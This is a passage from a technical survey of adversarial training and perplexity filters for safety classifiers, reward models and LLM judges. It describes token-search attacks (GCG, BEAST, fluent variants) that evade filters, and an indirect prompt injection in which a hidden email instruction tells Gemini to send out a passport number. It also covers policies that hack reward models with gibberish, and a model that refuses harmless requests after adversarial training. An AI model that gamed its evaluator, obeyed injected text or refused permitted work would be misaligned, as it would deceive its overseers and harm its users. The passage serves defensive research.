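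Howe and colleagues also have evidence that training on GCG's attacks did more than make the classifiers' gradients less useful to the search. They attacked the trained classifiers with BEAST, which needs a classifier's outputs but not its gradients. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time. A small language model proposes the next tokens, and the attack keeps the seven suffixes that most mislead the classifier. Its success rate fell at every model size, roughly in proportion to GCG's. If the training had only made the gradients less useful, BEAST should have worked as well as before. BEAST is the weaker attack, and they ran it with reduced settings, so a stronger gradient-free search might still find errors.

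Such errors clearly remained in other parts of the input. When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger classifiers kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones less. When it placed the string at the beginning, classifiers didn't reliably resist at any size, though Howe and colleagues ran this attack only once per model because it takes more compute. A developer who trains on suffixes alone shouldn't expect a safety classifier to withstand a user who can put the string anywhere.

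More attack compute also kept raising the success rate. Before adversarial training, an attack on one spam message that used a millionth of the classifier's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For classifiers without adversarial training, Howe and colleagues fit the relationship between the success rate $\rho$ and the attack compute $\kappa$ with

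$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b\,\kappa^a$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for each classifier. When $\rho$ is small, the left side is almost equal to $\rho$, so if $a = 1$, doubling the compute doubles the success rate. The curve has no compute threshold below which attacks always fail. After adversarial training, the success rate rose just as smoothly with compute, but from a lower starting point. This suggests the training made errors rarer or harder to reach without removing all of them, at least over the range tested.

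There is very little evidence of this kind for reward models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that the Adv-RM paper did not test its trained reward models against standard attacks. It also found no earlier work that trained retrievers or rerankers (models that score documents by their relevance to a query) to resist attacks like HotFlip and GCG. The paper studies reward models alongside these other scoring models, combines several adversarial training methods, and tests whether the robustness extends beyond the attack used in training.

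### What each side pays

Howe and colleagues compare the compute $D$ that a developer spends on adversarial training with the compute $A$ that an attacker then needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the points for each model size follow a line with a slope $s$ below 1, which means that

$$A \approx c\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.7, doubling the training compute would raise the compute an attack needs by only about 60%, and ten times the training compute would raise it fivefold. To keep the success rate constant, the developer therefore has to increase compute by a larger factor than the attacker does. The slopes were worse for the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models had a higher $c$, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might take more compute to attack than to defend,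 though the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

A developer does adversarial training once, and it protects against every attacker, while an attacker who searches separately for each input needs more compute every time. R2D2's training took 128 GPU-hours. At 20 minutes per GCG search and a success rate of 5.9%, an attacker would need about 5.6 GPU-hours per success, compared with one GPU-hour on Llama 2 7B Chat. An attacker could still get about 23 successes with the compute used to train R2D2.

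A suffix that works on many inputs is worse for the developer. Kim and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours to find each suffix, so the twenty training suffixes mentioned in their appendix would have taken about 240, while a DPO run took less than one. The attacker needed only one suffix to break Llama-IT on more than 90% of the test questions. Even if that suffix took ten times as long to find as each training suffix, the attacker would have used about half as much GPU time as the developer.

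A low success rate gives less protection against someone who can try repeatedly. A user could reword one harmful text 50 times and run a search on each version to get it past a safety classifier. If each search has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one will work 64% of the time. Keeping the classifier's weights private would stop the user from running GCG on it directly, but BEAST and the reinforcement learning that Zhang and colleagues used need only its outputs.

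The reward model or judge already scores a policy's answers during training, so searching for the evaluator's errors through those answers takes no extra compute. A developer trying to find the errors first needs extra compute for every token search. One standard GCG search uses as many evaluations as scoring eight of the policy's answers to each of 32,000 prompts.

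## Do unnatural strings teach a model anything useful?

A safety classifier that resists GCG after adversarial training may have learned to treat odd-looking text as a sign of harm, or to ignore that text and judge the rest. The training may instead have repaired a weakness that readable attacks also exploit, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes last. The classifier would behave differently in each case on inputs outside the training data.

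| What the model learned | Harmless odd text | Readable attacks | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| To react to odd text | Wrong verdicts | No improvement | Fails while its strings look odd, but may find plainer ones that work |
| To ignore odd text | Correct verdicts | Little improvement | Fails if the model ignores the new strings too |
| To resist a shared weakness | Little change | Fewer wrong verdicts | Has to find a different weakness |

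A readable attack could be a well-formed sentence placed after a harmful request, and learning to ignore gibberish would not teach a model to ignore that sentence.

All three predict at least some resistance to a new search. The chat models in the Purple Problem had almost none, so they must have learned something narrower. Howe and colleagues' classifiers did resist new searches, which fits all three, so only the other two columns can distinguish among the three.

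### Over-refusal after R2D2

The best-known evidence that models learn a crude rule is that R2D2's chat model tends to refuse harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues measured this with 40 short, harmless commands, such as explaining how to bake a chocolate cake, describing an island's culture or giving detailed instructions for knitting a scarf. One is about how to kill a Linux process, but hardly any of the others contain an alarming word. The researchers sent the commands through the model's chat template and checked by hand whether it answered.

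R2D2's model answered 17 of the 40 queries (42.5%) and refused the other 23, while Zephyr, its counterpart without adversarial training, answered all 40. With so few queries, the true answer rate for requests of this kind could be from about 29% to 58%, but chance can't explain the difference from Zephyr.

Earlier tests missed this because they measured safety and usefulness in different formats. Developers attack a chat model through its template, since that is how users reach it, but the standard way to run MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, leaves the template out. R2D2's model had learned to refuse in chats, and without the template it scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the template back, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none. ARC, another common test, is even less informative because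 it only compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so a model that would refuse the question can still get full marks.

The refusals also depended on how a request was phrased. R2D2's model refused a command to tell a story but agreed when the same request began with "Could you please". It also agreed to explain how to build a bomb when asked just as politely. Still, the model seems to have learned more than grammar, because it complied with politely rephrased harmful requests 12.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr. The automatic judge missed some harmful replies, so the true rates are probably higher, but a model that relied on grammar alone should have complied about as often as Zephyr.

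The 40 queries contain no odd text, so they don't directly test whether the model reacts to it. The shortcut was in the readable half of the training examples. Gibberish is even more conspicuous than a short command, so a model could plausibly use it the same way. To find out, a developer would have to append suffixes to harmless requests and count the refusals.

Over-refusal also occurs without gibberish. Xhonneux and colleagues' own method, CAT, trains a model on perturbed token vectors. After CAT, the share of harmless queries that the small chat model Phi-3-mini answered fell from 97.5% to 65%. A version of Zephyr trained with CAT answered 39 of the 40 harmless queries but refused 217 MMLU questions. The lack of harmless short commands in the training data is therefore a more likely cause than gibberish, and adding such commands should help, whatever the source of the attacks.

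Another of their experiments suggests that a model can resist GCG without recognising odd tokens. They trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, with a variant of the method that uses no ordinary data, and GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 17.5%. Training on the same requests and refusals without the perturbation changed the rate by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. So the model learned something from the perturbation that it didn't learn from the requests and refusals alone, even though it saw no gibberish suffixes in training. It could still have learned to react to unusual internal activations, which is much like reacting to odd text.

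### What optimised strings do inside a model

Training on gibberish can fix a weakness that readable attacks also exploit only if the two kinds of attack work in similar ways. Several studies have looked for meaning in optimised strings, but they used strings that make a model write or understand something, not ones that change a verdict.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts that make Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models write a chosen sentence word for word. They took 200 sentences each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful strings. The search succeeded for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences and 55% of the harmful strings on Llama 2 7B, and for 66% and 81% on Vicuna 7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training doesn't extend to prompts so unlike ordinary language. The harmful strings may also have been easier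 to elicit because they were among the most predictable texts in the comparison.

Some tokens in these prompts make sense. The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki", although the target sentences never do, and some of those for headlines contain "news" or "title". A readable prompt could use the same associations. But removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. Training on such strings is therefore likely to produce narrow fixes. If changing one token can disable a string, a small change to the weights may disable it too, without affecting whatever makes readable attacks work.

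Cherepanova and Zou also compared the model's hidden states at the end of each prompt. On a two-dimensional map, optimised prompts, random tokens and readable prompts formed separate clusters. A model could therefore learn to react to optimised gibberish quite easily, because its activations for such text already differ from those for other text. However, the readable prompts were all requests to repeat a sentence, so their shared wording may account for part of the separation.

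Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. For each of 100 ordinary instructions $p^*$, they drew 100 replies from Vicuna 7B and used GCG to find a prompt $p$ that made those replies as likely as possible. They measured how far apart the two prompts were by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the replies they produce:

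$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a reply to the original prompt. The divergence is zero if both prompts give every reply the same probability. When the original prompt was an instruction to describe how stars form, the divergence was 4.4 for the unreadable prompt and 16.3 for a readable prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the replies. A typical reply to the original was about 80 times less likely after the unreadable prompt and about 12 million times less likely after the readable one. GCG's result was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess was 92% of the time when GCG started from that guess, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

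These prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 graded whether each reply faithfully answered the original instruction, and gave the top grade to 71 of 100 replies from Vicuna 7B, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. So the strings must contain something that isn't specific to Vicuna. It could be leftover English, since the prompt about star formation still contains "of stars" and another keeps most of a phrase about a data model for a driver. But the odd tokens seem to contribute as well, because replacing random tokens did more damage to the unreadable prompts than to the originals.

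Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested which parts of an unnatural prompt matter. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that make Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, produce a given continuation exactly. They kept 208 successful prompts and deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all the tokens, since the search had to fill ten positions even when fewer were enough.

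The last token was almost never removable. It usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, even when everything before it was nonsense. Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements in each remaining position. Some tokens were *keywords*, which only a few related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were *fillers*, which could not be removed but could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens. Some of the same tests had similar effects on ordinary prompts, so the strings seem to work partly because of how the model processes any text.

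That is the best evidence here that gibberish and readable text can exploit the same weakness. For instance, a classifier that gives too much weight to the last few words should be vulnerable to both kinds of ending. But the experiment covers only strings that produce short, ordinary continuations, so it doesn't show whether a suffix that changes a verdict has the same structure.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, trained models on unnatural text. To make this text, they shuffled the words of a sentence and inserted special characters, then used a GCG-style search to change the tokens until two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, could translate the result back into the original. The researchers also asked other models plain questions about facts in the altered text to check that they understood it.

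| Text given to five other models | Correct on invented facts | Correct on simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with inserted characters | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The search therefore produced text that models understood much better than the shuffled version it started from, but less well than the original. Duan and colleagues also deleted tokens one by one and measured how much the model's final hidden state changed. Deleting tokens from the original sentence changed it most, and the model largely disregarded the others. An evaluator would need the same skill to ignore a suffix and judge the rest.

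Training improved this skill. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,333 mathematics questions, each with several worked solutions, then tested them on 654 unnatural questions. The models answered 31.8% correctly after training on unnatural questions, compared with 20.6% after training on the original wording and 11.9% after training on random tokens. Optimised gibberish can therefore teach a model something about other optimised gibberish that random gibberish can't. But these models learned to extract information from such strings, whereas an evaluator has to resist them.

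Their other training experiment is weaker evidence. They replaced the instructions in 1,000 examples with unnatural versions and kept the readable answers. The resulting models won about half of their comparisons with models trained on the original instructions, but a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone. On a mixed set of knowledge and reasoning tests, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7% after training on the original instructions, 54.7% with the unnatural ones and 51.6% with no instructions. The unnatural instructions made a larger difference for the 70B version, which scored 74.8% with them and 63.1% with none.

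Unlike a GCG suffix, Duan and colleagues' strings also had to preserve the meaning of a sentence, and the search did much worse when they excluded the sentence's own words. So these results make it plausible that training on suffixes teaches a model to ignore noise, but provide little evidence that it repairs a weakness shared with readable attacks. The answers GCG found by optimizing against a reward model are perhaps better evidence, because the highest-scoring ones contained relevant words in broken English.

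### Would a policy ever write such strings?

For a reward model, gibberish may be useful training data even if it teaches nothing about readable attacks. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the score, and the score itself doesn't keep the policy's output close to text a person would write. If gibberish gets the highest scores, the developer needs to protect against it. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on their examples as future work but have not tried it.

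Policies have drifted into odd text even without a scrambled vocabulary. The clearest case is in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which describes training a policy on mathematics problems with a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier to check answers. The researchers regularly sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o also check the policy's answers. The verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, and the training eventually collapsed. Most of the wrong answers that the verifier accepted were either a single character or long stretches of meaningless text. The verifier had done well on a fixed test set before training began, so that test did not reveal the weakness.

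*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper on models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports something similar. In an early training run, the agent learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its answers, until the judge accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a general style check against odd-looking output, so the judge didn't need adversarial training in this run.

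Other policies collapsed onto text that was short rather than strange. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, reports that 94% of the outputs in Zhao and colleagues' run became the same two-word heading. In Li and colleagues' runs, most of the collapsed policies converged on empty outputs within about 170 training steps.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model may explain this pattern. With the penalty, the policy $\pi$ maximises

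$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(q,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(q,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $q$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid q)\,e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$. Suppose that ordinary answers all earn about the same reward and that the starting model writes a certain odd string with probability $\varepsilon$. The string becomes more likely than all the ordinary answers together when its reward exceeds theirs by more than

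$$\beta \ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

The required lead depends heavily on the string's length, as some invented cases show.

| Odd string | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | Lead needed, $\beta = 0.1$ | Lead needed, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token with a probability of one in a million | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 20-token suffix with a perplexity of a million | 276 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 2,048 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 | 14,147 | 1,415 | 141 |

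On the Llama reward model, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scored an average of 16 to 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. That lead would be far too small to outweigh either penalty on 2,048 tokens of gibberish, but more than enough for a single odd token. A 20-token suffix falls in between, so whether GCG's suffixes are relevant to a reward model depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

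The policy also has to find the string. It learns only from answers it samples, and it would never happen to sample a 20-token suffix whose probability is 10^−120. It can reach such a suffix only through a series of more likely strings that each raise the reward. The increasingly complex code in the *Gaia2* run suggests that such a series sometimes exists.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger. If they become rare fast enough (a light tail), $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ grows at least in proportion to the error, and a strong enough penalty outweighs the reward from the largest errors. If they become rare more slowly (a heavy tail), the reward from an error eventually outgrows the penalty, however strong it is. Some policies can then earn unlimited reward while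 being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete search method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. Zhang and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the tail depends on both the gibberish's score and how likely the starting model is to write it.

A reward model that resists gradient search won't necessarily resist a policy trained against it, either. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a process reward model (one that scores each step of a solution) that withstood gradient attacks but still gave high rewards to such a policy's bad answers. This single case shows that the two kinds of optimisation can find different errors.

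A developer could bring them closer together by giving the token search the same penalty as the policy, so that it looks for bad answers that maximise

$$r(q,y) + \beta \log \pi_0(y \mid q)$$

The highest-value answer is the one the best possible policy would write most often. Searching for it would favour short or fairly probable strings over most of what GCG finds. This follows from the formula, but showing that such strings make better data would still take a training experiment.

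## What does a perplexity filter change?

A developer can also use a perplexity filter to reject unnatural strings before the evaluator scores them, without adversarial training. If the filter catches nearly all gibberish, the evaluator rarely receives any, and training on it achieves little. But filters also reject some harmless text, and attackers can search for strings that pass.

### Scoring the whole text or a short window

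A perplexity filter runs a language model over a text $x$ of $n$ tokens and computes its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The filter flags text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A token with probability $p$ contributes $-\log p$ nats, where log is the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of one in 20 contributes about 3 nats, and one with a probability of one in 8,100 contributes about 9.

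Suppose a harmful request has 40 tokens that average 3 nats, and a token search adds a suffix of 20 tokens that average 9.

| Text | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3 nats | 20 |
| Suffix alone | 9 nats | 8,100 |
| Request and suffix | 5 nats | 148 |
| The same suffix after 400 ordinary tokens | 3.3 nats | 27 |

On its own, the suffix has about 400 times the perplexity of the request. The request and suffix together have a perplexity of only 148, so a filter with a threshold of 200 would pass them. In a longer text, the suffix hardly affects the overall perplexity. Many filters therefore also score short windows, such as every run of ten tokens, and flag the text if any window exceeds a threshold. A window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100 however long the rest of the text is.

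Windows also make false alarms more likely. Ordinary text contains short improbable stretches, such as a foreign surname or a serial number, and one of them is enough to flag the whole text. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher threshold than one that scores the whole text at once.

### GCG and the first filters

Jain and colleagues tested the plain and windowed filters on GCG's attacks against five chat models. Each model computed the perplexities itself, and the threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. At most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the plain filter, and practically none passed the windowed one.

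The plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Across models, the rates ranged from 2.7% to 11.1% for the plain filter and from 2.5% to 16.2% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues thought it unacceptable to reject so many ordinary requests and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

False alarms like these outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 inputs to a safety classifier contains a GCG suffix, a filter that catches every suffix and flags 6.3% of ordinary inputs will raise about 63 false alarms for each attack it catches.

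Another early study, by Alon and Kamfonas, reached similar results. Nearly 90% of its GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes that the study found many false positives when perplexity was the only test. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier that uses both a text's length and its perplexity.

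Jain and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

Raising the weight $\alpha$ made the strings more fluent but less effective. When $\alpha$ was high enough for nearly all of them to pass the plain filter, only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked about as often as sending the request with no suffix. The best of three suffix lengths did better, with 52% of attacks succeeding and 32% passing the windowed filter. Because GCG could not easily make strings both fluent and effective, Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter worked even against an attacker who knew about it, at least with the search methods of the time.

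### Searches that produce fluent text

That conclusion turned out to depend on GCG. An earlier warning came from *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), which describes searches for unrelated texts that a model scores as similar or relevant. These attacks target scoring models, so they are closer to attacks on evaluators than most of the later work is. A perplexity filter could remove HotFlip's nonsense with few or no false positives. But to remove the more fluent results on two of the datasets, it would also have had to discard about 85% to 90% of the real text.

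*AutoDAN* (2023) showed that fluent search could work against chat models. Its gradient-based attack produced suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. Adding such a suffix to a typical prompt lowers the prompt's average perplexity, making it less likely to exceed the filter's threshold. The filter had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. Kim and colleagues similarly found adaptive inputs for the Purple Problem that had lower perplexity than natural ones.

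A recent example is *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to guide the search towards coherent text. The paper sets a separate perplexity threshold for each chat model, so that 10% of 5,000 ordinary English requests exceed it. The table compares these thresholds with the average perplexity of the attack prompts, with and without a guard model (a safety classifier) as an additional defence.

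| Chat model | Threshold | Attack prompts | Attack prompts with a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 245 | 44 | 79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 304 | 66 | 110 |
| Llama-3-8B | 378 | 78 | 123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 536 | 105 | 181 |

The averages are all far below the thresholds, although some individual prompts may exceed them. The thresholds differ by a factor of two for the same set of requests, so a developer can't copy a threshold from one model to another.

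With a guard model in place, the perplexity of the attack prompts rose by about 60% to 80%, possibly because fewer fluent prompts meet the search's extra conditions. If so, a stronger evaluator would also make the perplexity filter more useful, because attacks on the evaluator would have higher perplexity.

### The Gemini test

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a filter on Google's Gemini models. Gemini can read a user's email and take actions such as sending a message. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model retrieves. In this test, the attacker hid an instruction to send them the user's passport number.

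The researchers used three attacks: Beam Search, which adds a suffix of unreadable tokens, and Actor Critic and TAP, which produce readable instructions. The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the prompt couldn't dilute the suffix's effect on the score. A developer could do the same for a judge by scoring only the submitted answer, not the grading instructions.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught these shares of the attacks:

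| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% |

68.75% is exactly 11 in 16, which suggests that there were few attack strings. Scoring windows of 20 tokens raised detection of Beam Search to 90.5% at the same false positive rate. Even so, the readable and unreadable attacks differ sharply.

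Shi and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the newer Gemini 2.0, with the filter in place during the search. The filter lowered the success rate of Beam Search, which produces unreadable strings, from 98.6% to 68%.

The filter probably doesn't protect against readable attacks, even though the adaptive versions of Actor Critic and TAP succeeded only 75% and 62% of the time. The best attack that Shi and colleagues had prepared without the filter still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the filter in place. They suspect that some defences make the weakness harder for the search to find without fixing it.

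Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5, like the perplexity filter, helped most against Beam Search, so using the two together may add less than their separate results suggest.

### Evaluations in 2026

More recent tests confirm that readable attacks pass perplexity filters. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) compares several defences for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B against three attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo is a different method from AutoDAN.

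| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 57% | 32% | 24% |
| TAP | 76% | 76% | 33% | 23% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10% |

The perplexity filter made no difference. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, cut the success rates by roughly half or more because it classifies text by its meaning. So the system depends on the evaluator to stop readable attacks, and a perplexity filter in front of the evaluator won't catch the ones it misses.

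Pratap and colleagues tested a windowed filter on 100 human-written jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as online forums, that used role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records, including 346 in which the attack succeeded. The records combine the 100 prompts with six chat models and five thresholds, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would. If the filter missed all 100 prompts, it probably detects less than about 4% of such prompts. They also say that no threshold could separate these prompts from harmless ones, but they didn't measure how often the filter flags harmless prompts.

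### Harmless text with high perplexity

Perplexity depends on the language model's training data as well as on the text. A model trained on few financial reports will assign low probability to their vocabulary, even when the text is sensible. For example, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested adversarial documents placed among those a language model retrieves before answering a question. In a collection of financial texts, the genuine documents averaged a perplexity of 20.1 and the adversarial ones 11.4.

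The paper uses the AUC to summarise the overlap. This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one, so at 0.5 perplexity does not help to tell them apart. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 for two collections of general-knowledge questions and 0.197 for the financial texts. For the financial texts, a developer could flag *low* perplexity instead, but this would reject the most fluent genuine documents.

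Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as other likely sources of false alarms, though they didn't measure them. Rare languages should cause the same problem, because a language model is trained on little text in them and assigns their words low probabilities. The thresholds in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* come from English requests only, so a filter that flags 10% of those could flag far more in another language. A developer should measure false alarms separately for each kind of text the evaluator has to handle.

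### Filters for judges

For LLM judges, a filter has an advantage over paraphrasing because it leaves the answer unchanged. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* points out that paraphrasing an answer to disrupt an attack also changes its style and fluency, which the judge may be grading. The paper also favours detection over adversarial training, arguing that training takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse.

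Its own filter results are rather weak, though. The researchers mixed equal numbers of clean texts and texts with an attack phrase, then chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught. The scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, which the paper describes as fairly effective, but flagging every text in such a mix would score 0.67. The paper's figures imply that the filter caught 85% of the attacked texts and flagged about 23% of the clean ones in the best case, and caught 99% but flagged about 85% in the worst. The attack phrases were only two to four real words long, so they didn't raise the perplexity by much.

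Developers can also set the threshold from the answers a judge normally receives. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a ten-token window and sets the threshold so that the filter flags at most 5% of answers from a model that isn't attacking the judge.

Another filter, in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), flags texts with a perplexity below 5 or above 100. It also flags a text if one 50-token window has more than five times the perplexity of another. Comparing windows within a text makes the filter less dependent on the topic, because a specialised text may have high perplexity throughout, whereas an adversarial suffix causes a sudden jump. However, a short block of code in an ordinary explanation can also cause a jump.

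Unreadable strings may not be the main threat to judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compares 15 attacks on four judges that grade translations. The most successful attack combined fixed, mostly readable templates and worked in 94.55% of cases when the judge graded one answer at a time. On average, GCG did not raise the judges' grades after the paper adjusted for changes in the answer's quality. This result understates what GCG could do, because the attacks had limited budgets and GCG's strings often came from a search on a different model. But an attacker without access to the judge's weights would also have to search on a different model.

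### Which examples to train on

If a filter rejects improbable text, the attacker can only use changes that pass it. The inner part of the training objective becomes

$$\max_{\delta \in T(x),\;\mathrm{PPL}(x+\delta)\le\tau} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

An unrestricted search usually returns a string that the filter would reject. Training on that string lowers the evaluator's loss on an input it will never receive in deployment, and may not improve its performance on inputs that pass the filter. None of the studies above compared evaluators trained on filtered and unfiltered examples, so the choice must be based on what is known about the filters and what it takes to produce the examples.

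Filtering out plain GCG strings takes less compute than training against them, because a filter needs no search and can use a small language model, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. A filter can also catch strings that aren't in any training set. Adversarial training can then focus on the errors that the model still makes on inputs that pass the filter.

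The simplest way to find such errors is to run GCG as usual, apply the filter and discard the strings it flags, but this leaves very little data. If 1% pass, as in Jain and colleagues' least favourable result for the plain filter, each usable example takes about 100 searches. At 256,500 model evaluations per search, that is more than 25 million evaluations, even if every search succeeds.

Adding fluency to the search objective should take much less compute than discarding strings afterwards. With Jain and colleagues' best suffix length, 52% of attacks succeeded and 32% passed the windowed filter. If these two outcomes were independent, about 17% of searches would produce a usable example. Each example would then take around 1.5 million evaluations, still about six times as many as a successful search with no fluency term. The true share of usable searches may be lower because the strings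 that succeed are probably among the less fluent ones.

Newer methods may have narrowed that gap. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* reports average run times of 5 to 16 minutes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues reported 20 minutes for GCG on a model of similar size. However, the hardware may have differed, and the times don't account for failed searches.

Fluent examples also need more careful labeling than gibberish, because adding a readable sentence to a harmful request might turn it into a harmless question. Someone has to check at least a sample of them. Fluent examples resemble natural attacks, which a language model or a person may be able to write with less computation.

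Token search is still useful for finding odd strings that just pass the filter. Beam Search found such strings in the adaptive test on Gemini, and people or language models are unlikely to write them. A developer should include the deployed filter in the search, with its actual threshold and window length. Pushing perplexity further below the threshold is unnecessary and would lose examples that a real attacker could use.

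Unfiltered gibberish becomes useful for training again if flagged text goes to a second evaluator. This fits Jain and colleagues' suggestion to treat flagged text with other defences. The second evaluator receives gibberish along with harmless code, formulas and text in rare languages. Its training data should contain all of these, correctly labelled, so that it learns to judge improbable text instead of rejecting it all. The same data suits a single evaluator with no filter, which may be the only practical option for a service that handles a lot of code or many languages.

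### Reward models without a filter

A reward model that scores a policy's answers often has no filter in front of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, sent their gibberish straight to the reward model. The penalty for drifting from the starting model partly serves as a filter, but it depends on an answer's total log-probability, while perplexity depends on the average. If a 100-token answer averages 3 nats per token, replacing one token with a token of 14 nats raises the perplexity only from 20 to 22. Even in a ten-token window around the odd token, the perplexity reaches only 60. A filter would therefore miss most of the short strings that fool judges.

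A filter on whole-text perplexity might also miss long gibberish that repeats itself, as Zhang and colleagues' examples do, because language models are good at predicting repetition. If the first 50 tokens average 9 nats and the next 1,998 repeat them at 0.5 nats each, the perplexity of the whole text is about 2. A windowed filter would catch the opening, and a lower bound on perplexity like the one in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* would catch the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't report perplexities, so it isn't clear how well either would work on their strings.

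A developer who adds a perplexity filter to reinforcement learning could give every flagged answer a low reward. The filter should compute perplexity with a fixed model, such as the initial policy. As the policy learns to write a string, it assigns that string a higher probability, so a filter that used the current policy would gradually stop flagging it.

False alarms do more damage here than in front of a safety classifier, because the policy learns from them. If the filter often flags correct code or answers in a rare language, the policy will learn to avoid writing them. Training the reward model on gibberish, paired with good answers that also have high perplexity, makes more sense for a policy that needs to write such text.

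## Does the robustness reach natural attacks?

A chat model can resist token search and still comply when someone rewords the request in plain English. Mazeika and colleagues tested the model trained with R2D2 against 15 attacks, several of which produce readable text, and also sent it the harmful requests without an attack. The results concern a chat model's refusals, so they apply to evaluators only by analogy.

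### R2D2's results by attack

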